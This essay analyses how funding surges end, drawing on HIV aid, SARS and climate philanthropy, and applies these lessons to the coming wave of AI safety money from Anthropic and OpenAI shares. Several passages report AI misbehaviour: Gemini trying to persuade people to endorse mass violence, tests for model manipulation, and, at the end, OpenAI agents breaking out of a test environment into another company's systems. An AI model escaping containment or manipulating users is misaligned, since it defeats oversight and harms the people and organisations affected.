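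Predictions of the toll of HIV funding cuts depend on models. In 2025 UNAIDS projected about 6 million additional infections and 4 million additional deaths by 2029 if American-supported HIV services collapsed. The services did not collapse. American payments fell by about a third and treatment mostly continued, so the projection is for a much worse disruption than the one that occurred.

UNAIDS now says that meeting its 2030 targets would prevent 3.2 million infections and 1.3 million deaths compared with the current path. The world was already missing those targets before the cuts, so these numbers are not an estimate of the cuts' effect. A good estimate will need several more years of surveys and death records, and cuts have also reduced the testing that would supply some of the data.

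More reductions are likely. At the Global Fund's replenishment summit in November 2025, donors pledged $11.34 billion, less than the $18 billion target and the $15.7 billion pledged in the previous round, though some donors had yet to announce their pledges. The Fund had already cut $1.43 billion from grants under way. According to KFF, the American government plans to give countries $7.3 billion less for HIV over five years than in the previous five.

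UNAIDS, which coordinates HIV work, lost a larger share of its funding than the work itself did. Donor governments' payments to UNAIDS fell by 65% in 2025, from $169 million to $60 million, though a little of the drop came from the Netherlands having paid its 2025 contribution a year early. In her foreword to UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026), its director, Winnie Byanyima, writes that the agency's future came into question this year.

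### When an outbreak ends

SARS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003. It had disappeared by the middle of 2004, and research money then disappeared too. Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi, who develop vaccines in Texas, had a candidate SARS vaccine ready by 2016 but could not find anyone to pay for human trials. With no patients left, the vaccine had no market, and researchers could not test whether it prevented the disease.

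Hotez has argued that finishing those trials would have saved time in 2020. He may be right, although a vaccine against SARS might not have worked against COVID-19, and the greatest benefit might have been early safety data. Some coronavirus research did continue. After a related disease, MERS, appeared in 2012, a group that included NIH scientists worked out how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that best provokes immunity, and several of the main COVID-19 vaccines used that method. The group could do this work while coronaviruses were out of the news partly because some members had permanent jobs in a government laboratory.

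Funders can also move money to the next emergency. In February 2016 President Obama asked Congress for about $1.9 billion to fight Zika, a virus that mosquitoes spread and that can damage babies' brains before birth. Congress did not act, so in April the administration moved $589 million from other accounts, including $510 million meant for Ebola. It also took about $44 million from preparedness grants to state and local health departments. Congress approved $1.1 billion in September, after Zika had been spreading in Florida for two months. Moving the Ebola money was sensible given the delay, but some of it was meant to support years of disease surveillance in poorer countries. Ebola returned to the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,000 people.

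The money for COVID-19 lasted longer and ended more abruptly. In March 2025 the US health department moved to take back about $11.4 billion in grants, mostly from state and local health departments, arguing that the pandemic was over. Many departments were using the grants for laboratories, data systems and staff who also worked on other diseases. A federal judge blocked the cuts in the 23 states that had sued and in the District of Columbia, which had also sued, but not elsewhere, so a programme's survival depended partly on whether its state had sued.

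In August 2025 the department also said it would end 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop vaccines with mRNA, the technology behind two of the main COVID-19 vaccines. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against infections like COVID-19 and flu. Many vaccine researchers replied that the vaccines prevent severe illness and that manufacturers can adapt them to a new virus within weeks, which matters most at the start of a pandemic. Lobbying by suppliers usually helps to protect vaccine contracts, but it could do little against a health secretary who objected to the technology.

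One of the affected companies, Moderna, found another funder. The department had cancelled its contract for a bird flu vaccine in May, and in December the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations agreed to put up to $54 million into a late-stage trial. Donors had created the coalition after the Ebola epidemic, so an institution from one funding surge helped pay for a project from another. The Pandemic Fund was also still making grants in 2026. The coalition and the fund both get money from many countries, and neither has to wait for the US Congress before each decision.

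### Climate donors who left

American climate funders retreated from carbon pricing after 2010 but kept funding other work on climate change. The nine foundations in Nisbet's first study gave about $123 million a year, and the 19 in the second gave about $111 million. The second figure omits some of ClimateWorks' grants, so the true total may not have fallen. A small group that worked on carbon pricing would have seen its funding collapse while overall climate funding stayed roughly flat.

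Something similar may be happening now. In March 2025 Breakthrough Energy, the climate organisation that Bill Gates founded, laid off dozens of staff, including its US and European policy teams. Its investment arm continued. The Bezos Earth Fund stopped supporting the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' plans to cut emissions; the fund said a three-year grant had simply expired. In October, Gates published an essay arguing that climate change would not end civilisation and that leaders should judge climate spending by how much it improves people's lives. With governments cutting health aid, he thought some money would do more good if spent on vaccines.

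Some donors pledged more money as others withdrew. In January 2025, when the United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement, Michael Bloomberg's foundation said it and other American funders would cover the country's share of the UN climate secretariat's budget.

Nobody yet knows whether total giving has fallen. The latest estimate from ClimateWorks Foundation shows growth, but it covers 2024, before these decisions. Its range is also so wide that several large donors could leave without visibly changing the total. The organisations they had funded would feel the loss immediately, particularly in policy work, where few other donors pay salaries.

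### Why the money left and what survived

A funding surge can end while people still need the work, because supporters tied their argument for it to a goal that has been met or a threat that has passed. Campaigners had asked Congress to double the NIH budget, and once it did, they had no equally simple demand to keep the budget growing. SARS research lost its money because the disease had gone.

Funding can also fall because donors run short of money, as in Round 11, and this can happen much faster when the money comes from one company or one fortune. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, charities lost a major donor within days. Political decisions can be just as sudden, and good results offer limited protection from them. The administration froze PEPFAR's work even though the program had support from both parties, some of the best evidence in foreign aid, and continued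 funding from Congress.

When funding declines slowly, organizations have time to choose what to keep, as the Global Fund did in 2011 when it protected essential services. Providers had no such time when funding was frozen in 2025. Some of the damage was out of proportion to the money saved, because a clinic that has dismissed its outreach workers cannot get them back or regain its patients' trust by reopening a month later.

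HIV treatment survived best, for several reasons that are hard to separate. Stopping it would kill identifiable patients, the American waiver covered it, and governments prioritized it. Many governments had also already begun to pay for part of it. Foreign donors paid for 38% of treatment in eastern and southern Africa in 2024, while they paid for 83% of prevention across sub-Saharan Africa. The contrast suggests that having a second funder helps, but the countries with more money of their own also had stronger health services, which would have helped anyway.

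The programmes that survived were not always the ones that did the most good. The number of circumcisions fell by half, even though this single, cheap operation lowers a man's risk of HIV infection for life. Use of lenacapavir, a new PrEP drug injected twice a year, grew from about 6,000 people in five African countries in March 2026 to 175,000 in nine by October, according to UNAIDS. The drug may prove to be the best tool against HIV in decades, and the Global Fund and other donors had set money aside for it. But people need an HIV test before they can have the injection, and the community groups that used to find many of those at highest risk have lost much of their staff.

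## The money coming to AI safety

AI safety has already had one funding surge, which collapsed in 2022 when a donor with a cryptocurrency fortune went bankrupt after giving the field tens of millions of dollars in about six months. The money the field now expects is thousands of times larger on paper. But nearly all of it is still in shares, the largest Anthropic pledges are not legally binding, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety.

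### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. In February 2022 FTX's charitable arm launched the Future Fund to reduce long-term threats to humanity, including pandemics and advanced AI. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million across all its causes.

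About $20 million of that went to AI safety, rising to $32 million by August, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. The largest grant it lists is $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit that was building an AI research assistant. Lionel Levine of Cornell University got $1.5 million for work on the theory of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), and a programme that taught students about AI safety got $490,000. At its pace through August, the fund would have given AI safety about $64 million in a year. Coefficient Giving, probably the field's largest funder, gave about $46 million in 2023.

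In early November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the exchange could not pay them. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its promises. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

Even grantees who had received their money could lose it. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate repay creditors by reclaiming some of the payments the company made in the three months before the filing, and older ones if there was fraud. Grantees had to return many of the grants made after 11 August, according to the *Overview*. In 2023 the estate asked a court for records of $6.5 million that FTX had given the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Effective Ventures, which hosted several effective altruist organisations,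 agreed to pay the estate about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. A small organisation that had already spent its grant on salaries could owe money it did not have.

The effect on careers is harder to measure. Some people who had been donating to AI safety from well-paid jobs had left those jobs to start organisations of their own. When the fund disappeared, money for the field fell back to roughly its earlier level, but more people were now applying for it. Funders therefore turned down projects they would have supported a year before, much as the NIH did after its budget stopped growing. One person in the field has guessed that hundreds of people made career changes that only made sense with FTX's money, but nobody has counted them. Funding did eventually recover, and in 2025 Coefficient gave more than four times as much to technical AI safety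 research as the Future Fund had given to AI safety in 2022, but three years is a long time for people who need a salary to wait.

Donations from Anthropic's staff should be safer once made. Jeff Kaufman, who works in biosecurity, points out in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that nobody could reclaim gifts of honestly earned shares, even if the whole AI industry crashed. A crash would still shrink gifts that donors had promised but not yet made.

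### Anthropic's shares

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, which raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading, closed at $97.17, and had fallen to $87.64 by the following Monday (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The table shows what the charitable commitments were worth at the listing price.

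| Commitment | Value at $83 a share | Who decides where it goes | When it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70bn | Anthropic's board, for now | No timetable |
| Staff pledges and Anthropic's matching gifts | $66bn | Mainly individual staff | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Founders' pledges | $112bn | The seven founders | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

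The staff figure comes from TechCrunch, a technology news site, which estimated staff pledges at $23 billion and the matching gifts at $53 billion when the share price was about $95. Including the Public Benefit Fund, TechCrunch's total was $156 billion. Four days later, the same shares were worth about $144 billion. That $12 billion drop is six times what Coefficient Giving expects to give away in 2026.

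Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund a month before the listing, in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The fund is a company that Anthropic owns outright, so Anthropic can choose between different forms of giving. Anthropic has put in 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the June total. The board can add up to 2% more each time the share price rises by half. The price must first close above the threshold on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, according to the listing documents quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). The first threshold is $124.50. Until Anthropic sets up a separate way to run the fund, its board can give the shares away, transfer them or sell them.

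Staff pledges are more firmly charitable. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation programme, and Anthropic matches share pledges three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. It recorded $541 million in costs for the programme in 2025. But a lockup, which stops insiders from selling straight after a listing, covers most holders for up to 180 days. Many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

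Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. This is the largest commitment and the least certain. Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its listing documents, and the founders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients. Their lockup lasts up to a year, although they can sell some shares after about six months.

Anthropic has said that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. The commitments in the table come to about a sixth of the company, so either TechCrunch's estimate for staff is low or Anthropic counts its shares differently.

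### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI and owns about 26% of it. Estimates of the stake's value range from about $130 billion, in Olson (2026), *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, to about $220 billion. The difference comes almost entirely from the OpenAI valuation used, about $500 billion for the low estimate and $850 billion for the high one.

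The foundation's grants have been tiny by comparison. The most complete figures come from an AI-generated article on a Chinese finance site, 理财随手记 (2026), *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？*, so they should be treated with some caution. According to the article, the foundation granted about $7.6 million in 2024 and $41 million in 2025, then approved $1 billion and paid out several hundred million in the first eight months of 2026. The $1 billion does match a public pledge the foundation made for the year. It would be 0.6% of the foundation's assets, which were about $167 billion at the end of 2025.

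Little of the money that can be traced has gone to AI safety. In 2025 nearly all of it, $40.5 million, went to 208 American community nonprofits. In 2026 the foundation gave another $50 million to 163 such groups, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). It also gave more than $125 million that year for medical and biological data (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026). It has promised a further $25 billion for health and what it calls AI resilience, but has published no deadline for spending it.

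AI resilience is the OpenAI Foundation programme closest to AI safety. The foundation says the programme is meant to support technical solutions that increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks, which could include both alignment research and software that protects hospitals from hackers. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, joined the foundation's board. His appointment makes larger safety grants more likely, but it doesn't commit any money to them.

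### Coefficient Giving's growth

Coefficient Giving already has staff who choose grants, and it is growing quickly. It was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, more than twice its 2025 total, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). That total covers every cause it supports, including malaria and farm animals. Even if global health alone received 1.5 times the entire 2025 budget, AI safety funding would still have grown. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion.

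Most of Coefficient's money still comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, so its growth is only partly tied to Anthropic's money. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and the couple moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, also says it is spending faster because it expects other donors to arrive.

### From assets to yearly giving

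The best-known estimate of the coming money is by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) added up three sources in May 2026, before the listing and before Anthropic announced its fund.

| Source | Ransohoff's calculation, May 2026 | Estimate | Later figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of $850bn | $220bn | $130–220bn |
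| Anthropic's founders | 80% of 13% of $900bn | $90bn | $112bn |
| Anthropic's staff, with matching | An older estimate, adjusted | $60bn | $66bn |
| Public Benefit Fund | Not yet announced | – | $70bn |
| Total | | $370bn | $378–468bn |

Ransohoff then assumed a 10% payout rate (the share of assets that donors give away in a year), which gives $37 billion a year. If both companies doubled in value and donors gave 15%, annual giving would pass $100 billion.

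The estimate of the assets has held up well, partly by luck. Anthropic listed at a valuation about two-thirds higher than the $900 billion Ransohoff used, but the founders' pledge grew by only about a quarter, to $112 billion, which implies that they own between 9% and 10% of the company rather than 13%.

The payout rate is much more doubtful. Ransohoff chose 10% because foundations pay out 5–9% a year on average and donor-advised funds (charitable accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them choose grants later) pay out 20–25%. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, challenged this in a public debate with Berger in July, published as Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. Reich said that wealthy people have tended to give only 1–1.5% a year, even after earlier booms and public campaigns urging them to give more. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third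 Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) makes the same point, quoting the journalist Michael Kavate, who could think of only two major billionaires, MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney, who had consistently given away 10% or more a year.

Reich was especially critical of donor-advised funds, which wealth advisers were already marketing to Anthropic's staff. The law sets no minimum payout for these funds, and the firms that hold the accounts earn fees on the money left in them. Berger replied that the funds pay out about 20% a year on average, well above the 5% typical of private foundations. Reich accepted that the industry reports about 15–20%, but said some account owners give nothing for decades, which the average doesn't show. In any one year, more than a third of accounts make no grants.

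An average payout rate can also mislead when many accounts open at once. Suppose two people each put $100 million into an account, and one gives away 40% of the balance every year while the other gives nothing. Together they pay out 20% in the first year, 15% in the second and 11% in the third, because a growing share of the remaining money belongs to the person who never gives. New deposits can keep the national average high, but a single wave of deposits from Anthropic's staff would not be replenished in this way.

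Reich and Ransohoff are also measuring different things. Reich's 1–1.5% describes what rich people do with wealth that is still their own. That fits Anthropic's founders, who can change their minds. It fits the OpenAI Foundation badly, because a foundation cannot spend its assets on yachts, and Berger expects it to become a private foundation with a legal minimum of 5%. A better estimate would use a different rate for each source:

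- 5% of the OpenAI Foundation's $220 billion is $11 billion.
- 20% of the staff's $66 billion is about $13 billion.
- 1.2% of the founders' $112 billion is about $1.3 billion.

This comes to roughly $26 billion a year, with nothing from the Public Benefit Fund. If the OpenAI Foundation instead stays at $1 billion a year and staff accounts pay out 5%, the total is about $6 billion a year. Neither figure is a forecast for 2027, when most of the shares will have only just become available.

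At least some money will probably come, because Anthropic has now listed at a higher value than Ransohoff assumed and has already recorded hundreds of millions of dollars in matching costs in its accounts. Some sceptics still expect very little. Share prices could fall, donors could lose interest, and charities could hire staff in expectation of money that never comes. Much of the excitement does rest on conversations among people who all expect the same two companies to make them rich or fund their work.

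These donors may also have more reason to give quickly than donors in past booms did. Many of them think AI will transform the world within about ten years. Reich pointed out that someone who believes this has a strong reason to give now, because the dangerous period is close and charity may matter less in a world of plenty. Their giving in 2027 will be a fair test of how firmly they believe it.

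### AI safety's share

Even a very large increase in giving could go mostly to causes other than AI safety. Anthropic does most of its safety research in-house, where the research also has commercial value. Its example of a use for the Public Benefit Fund is helping workers displaced by AI. Anthropic's other recent commitments include $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. The clearest exception is $40 million in 2026 for Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Canelakes classes this as policy spending rather than charity, but it still counts as AI safety funding.

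Staff may be more interested in the field. Many have ties to effective altruism, which has long treated AI as a leading risk but also sends a lot of money to malaria nets and animal welfare. Some AI safety groups will refuse part of what they are offered. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies or their executives because it has to judge the companies' products.

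Coefficient had spent about 12% of its money on AI safety by the time of the *Overview*, and the Future Fund's share was about 15% in its first months. Both cared about the subject far more than most philanthropists do, so the table uses 12% as a rough high case. The low case, 2%, is only a guess.

| Total giving a year | AI safety gets 2% | AI safety gets 12% |
|---|---|---|
| $6bn | $0.1bn | $0.7bn |
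| $26bn | $0.5bn | $3.1bn |
| $37bn | $0.7bn | $4.4bn |

The lowest figure is less than Coefficient gave to technical AI safety research in 2025, and the highest is about thirty times what Coefficient gave. An organisation that plans for one and gets the other will be badly wrong. The total amount of new money is a poor guide on its own, because a 12% share of $6 billion is worth about as much as a 2% share of $37 billion.

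### The people who choose the grants

Julian Hazell, who works at Coefficient, has estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. In November 2025 Coefficient's technical safety team had three grant investigators, and Longview Philanthropy, another large adviser to donors in the field, had six people making AI grants. Tyler John, a grantmaker who used to work at Coefficient, has said he saw proposals that probably deserved money delayed too long or rejected because nobody had time to assess them.

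Coefficient's recent growth supports this. Its technical safety grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, while the team roughly tripled in size. Hazell reported that the impact per dollar stayed about the same. If that is right, good projects had gone unfunded because there were too few staff to review applications, and the field could absorb much faster growth in one year than it could sustain over many. But the people who judged the quality of the grants were colleagues of those who chose them, and most of the projects were too new to have produced much.

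The number of evaluators may also limit grantmaking less than it seems to. Coefficient's three investigators handled about $47 million each in 2025. If all 30 to 60 evaluators worked at that rate, they could direct between $1.4 billion and $2.8 billion a year, enough for four of the six cases in the table.

They probably could not keep that up, because it depends on very large grants. One $36 million grant to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might resist control, equalled about a quarter of Coefficient's technical safety total for the year. Few organisations in the field can use that much. Coefficient's average AI safety grant used to be $1.67 million. At that size, giving away $4.4 billion would take more than 2,600 grants a year, or between 44 and 88 per evaluator worldwide.

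## Which effects to expect in AI safety

Most of Anthropic's staff cannot give away their shares until spring 2027, so their money has hardly begun to change AI safety. But the field's existing funders grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, and that growth gives some early evidence of which effects to expect.

### Other funders and governments

Other foundations seem to be expanding along with Coefficient Giving. If crowding out were under way, they would be holding back. The table uses figures from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list of funders kept by a platform for small AI safety grants. Many are best guesses, and Coefficient's figure for 2026 covers all catastrophic risks, not just AI.

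| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | – | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m |
| Six smaller funders | $32m | $93m |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m |

Seven funders besides Coefficient have figures for both years. Together they expect to give $436 million in 2026, up from $157 million, so they are growing at least as fast as Coefficient. But this compares planned giving with actual giving, and some of the growth comes from Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) used to rely on Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. In 2026 Moskovitz added $29 million to its main round. Tallinn did not cut back when this richer donor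 arrived. He gave $34 million, about the same as the year before, so the fund's growth came entirely from Moskovitz.

There is less sign of crowding in. According to an earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, AI's growing prominence had not yet brought much money from newly convinced donors. Some funding arrangements do encourage crowding in. Tallinn offered $10 million to Lightcone Commons, a new shared grantmaking round, on condition that others gave $10 million. Coefficient Giving points out that many groups want to get less than half of their income from any one funder, so a dollar from someone else can let them accept about one more dollar from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

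Governments could also hold back. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes the public bodies that test AI models as small teams that rely on outside experts. The American and British institutes depend on companies' cooperation, while the EU AI Office was due to gain enforcement powers in August 2026. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, directed $700,000 to two nonprofits, FAR.AI and Apart Research, to test whether AI models manipulate people. The EU AI Office needed these tests but lacked the capacity to run them.

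An official who expects charities to supply such tests has less reason to ask for a bigger budget. The mechanism is the same as in health aid, but these bodies have little money of their own to withdraw, so crowding out would mostly keep their budgets from growing. A comparison of budgets before and after the surge would miss this. Founders Pledge also reports that political support for the British institute has weakened, but there is no sign that philanthropy caused this.

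### Competition for staff

HIV programmes hired doctors away from health ministries. In AI safety, AI companies are the highest bidders for staff. They can offer extremely high wages and access to the best models, as Campos and Schiff note in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. They also hire people who run the field's philanthropy. By early 2025 Anthropic had hired Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, to work on safety planning (Fortune, 2025). Joe Carlsmith, who had led a research team at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic that November to help design the character of its model Claude (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*).

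These moves resemble the loss of senior managers in Mozambique, because someone who has spent years judging AI safety grants is very hard to replace. But a few well-known cases are weak evidence about a whole field, and some people move the other way. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. Philanthropic money could encourage more such moves by letting nonprofits pay better, and employees who have become rich can afford to leave.

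Government institutes are the most likely to lose staff, since they cannot easily match what companies or well-funded nonprofits offer. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said the American and British institutes already struggle to keep staff, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

Unlike the donors in Mozambique, AI safety funders already pay for training. In 2025 Coefficient gave nearly $40 million to MATS, a research fellowship, and $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses, according to *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, a post on a forum for effective altruists. The two grants equal about 16% of Coefficient's total in Manifund's list, although they may cover more than one year. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security, but some do that work at AI companies,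 so part of this money trains the companies' future employees.

The shortage is also uneven. One person with five or six years of lobbying experience replied to the forum post saying they could find almost no AI safety jobs to apply for in Britain. Funders may have to fund advocacy jobs before employers compete to hire advocates.

### Work that funders may pass over

In AI safety, as with shared laboratories in public health, no single group has much reason to pay for results that everyone uses. Testers do not record the conditions of their tests, so the same model can get different scores on the same test, and researchers cannot compare or build on one another's findings. Founders Pledge gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, which has developed a common format for test results that the American institute has adopted. Coefficient's grant to Redwood Research was about 580 times as large.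 Other funders may also support the coalition's kind of work. No single group would have much reason to pay for a shared record of AI incidents either.

Coordination between groups is similar. When Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model, dozens of organisations developed their responses separately, and some contradicted one another in public. Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit, now runs standing groups for about 130 organisations. It took on two of these groups from organisations that could not keep running them.

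The Astralis Foundation is dedicated to funding work outside the United States and Britain, and supports groups in Europe and Asia, including China. It expects to give about 5% of the 2026 total in the table. American donors cannot easily fill the remaining funding gap, because groups that work on European policy have more influence if their funders are visibly European.

Lobbying is the most disputed case. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm spent $310,000 in 2025, while eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying, according to the forum post. These figures exaggerate the gap because the companies also lobby on taxes, competition law and other issues. A fairer comparison is OpenAI, which spent $2.99 million, about ten times as much as the Center's lobbying arm. The gap has probably narrowed since Anthropic began to fund Public First Action. Transformer's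 *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that the group has passed at least $5.5 million to political committees without naming its donors. Public grant records therefore understate how much money goes to advocacy.

The Center for AI Policy, an earlier lobbying group, has closed. According to *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, the causes included its own hiring mistakes as well as funders who preferred research and set a very high bar for advocacy.

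### Donors who own the companies

Mission drift is a bigger danger for AI safety than crowding out, because much of the new money will come from shares in companies that people in the field study and may want to restrain.

Suppose an Anthropic employee has promised $10 million in shares to charity, and a law that paused the training of larger models would halve the share price. The law would cost the employee's chosen charities $5 million, so even someone who wants none of the money for themselves has a reason to favour safety work that lets the company keep growing. If thousands of employees each give a little more to technical research and a little less to campaigns for a pause, the research groups will grow faster than the campaigns, even if nobody at Anthropic tells employees where to give.

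There are already signs of this pressure. Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might review the company, according to Transformer. He has also argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. Campos and Schiff think close ties to the industry may limit the main safety organisations' ability to fund work that AI companies would consider hostile. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". But Elmore is not neutral, since Coefficient turned her group down, and its staff may simply think a pause is a bad idea.

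The usual reply is that people at AI companies disagree with one another and often with their bosses. Pho and Waldron found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (2026) that OpenAI employees' political donations differed from their leaders' and looked more like Anthropic's. By March 2026 Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to campaigns for four politicians who favour AI safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a political committee that supports AI safeguards, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

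These gifts show that donors will support some regulation, but Anthropic supports some too. It says that transparency is no longer enough and that governments should be able to verify companies' safety claims and enforce safe practices. Critics doubt its proposals go far enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, who helps choose grants for Lightcone Commons, thought a leaked Anthropic draft bill would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). A harder test would be whether Anthropic's employees give to groups that want Anthropic to stop.

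AI companies have critics with money. The Center for AI Safety signed a public statement against Anthropic the day before Anthropic's shares began trading (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). More than 100 people then protested outside the company's headquarters, including a researcher who had resigned from it in September (Nolan, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026).

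Industry money has not silenced every recipient either. FAR.AI showed that Google's Gemini would try to persuade people to endorse mass violence, and Google then sharply reduced this behaviour. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, FAR.AI's funders include a safety fund backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies that includes Google. But finding a fault that a company can fix threatens it much less than arguing that it should stop building larger models. All these critics also established themselves before Anthropic's employees could become a main source of the field's money.

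Grant data support part of the worry. The forum post counted only three policy grants among the 158 AI grants that Coefficient listed for 2025. It missed some because the writer searched for the word "policy", and a reader soon named five more. Eight would still be only 5% of the grants, though there may be others, and the count ignores grant size. Of the larger funders in Manifund's list, SFF is the clearest supporter of restricting AI. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. SFF gave about 6% of the 2025 total. SFF and Lightcone Commons, whose evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of a pause, expect to give about 6% of the 2026 total. Both also fund plenty of other work, so the share going to efforts to restrict AI is probably lower.

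But the field already favoured research when most of its money came from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. This suggests that conflicts of interest are not the only cause, though it doesn't rule them out, because Moskovitz also had a stake in Anthropic. Another cause is American law, which allows ordinary charities to do only a little lobbying and gives donors no tax deduction for gifts to groups that can lobby freely. In the forum post's example, someone who earns $5 million and gives $1 million in cash saves $341,250 in federal tax if the gift goes to a charity and nothing if it goes to a lobbying group.

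Anthropic's matching scheme could make the difference much larger. Company matching programmes and most donor-advised funds cannot give much to lobbying groups. If Anthropic's scheme follows that pattern, a long-serving employee's $100,000 in shares would become $400,000 for a research charity but stay at $100,000 for a lobbying group. Even ignoring the tax, the employee would have to think lobbying four times as valuable per dollar to prefer it. Charities that campaign for a pause without much lobbying, such as PauseAI US, could still receive the match.

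Some organisations have tried to protect their independence. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient and Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) now by default donate to the Against Malaria Foundation any shares they acquire by investing in AI companies. Other groups, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI, had no published policy on gifts from AI company staff when Transformer checked in March 2026. But if most new donations come from AI shares, the groups that accept them will grow faster than the groups that refuse, which will change the field's makeup even if no organisation changes its views.

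The most likely shift is in the mix of work. Existing critics will probably continue much as before while research and testing grow several times larger. That may be the right mix if technical research is the best way to reduce the danger, but the donors' preferences would not be good evidence that it is.

### One funder and one kind of wealth

Coefficient supplied 72% of the money in Manifund's list for 2025. It expects to supply at most 54% in 2026, and less if some of its $1 billion goes to risks other than AI. But counting Coefficient and SFF as separate funders understates the concentration, because Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient, also provides 46% of SFF's main round. A group that Coefficient turns down can still get a second opinion from SFF, because different people recommend SFF's grants.

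Coefficient is open about the drawbacks of relying on it. It says it was slow to recognise that advances in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that a smaller fund had already been paying for some. It also says that some conservative groups that could do useful work on AI policy may not suit Good Ventures. Coefficient estimates that the grants it recommends to other donors are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next AI safety dollar. It is recruiting donors, so it has a reason to make the opportunities sound good, but it is also in effect admitting that its main donors leave good projects unfunded.

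Donations from Anthropic's employees could make the field less dependent on one couple's judgement. They would also concentrate funding in a different way, because the employees share an employer, many of the same friends and a large financial interest. If they also let Coefficient decide where their money goes, as busy people with new fortunes may well do, the field will gain donors but hardly any independent opinions. Similarly, American climate philanthropy had several foundations but ended up with one plan for a carbon cap.

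### If AI shares fall

TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the share prices of the companies being scrutinized. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI brought in researchers from METR and Redwood to investigate, and Redwood runs largely on philanthropic money. If AI shares crashed, that money could disappear when another investigation was needed.

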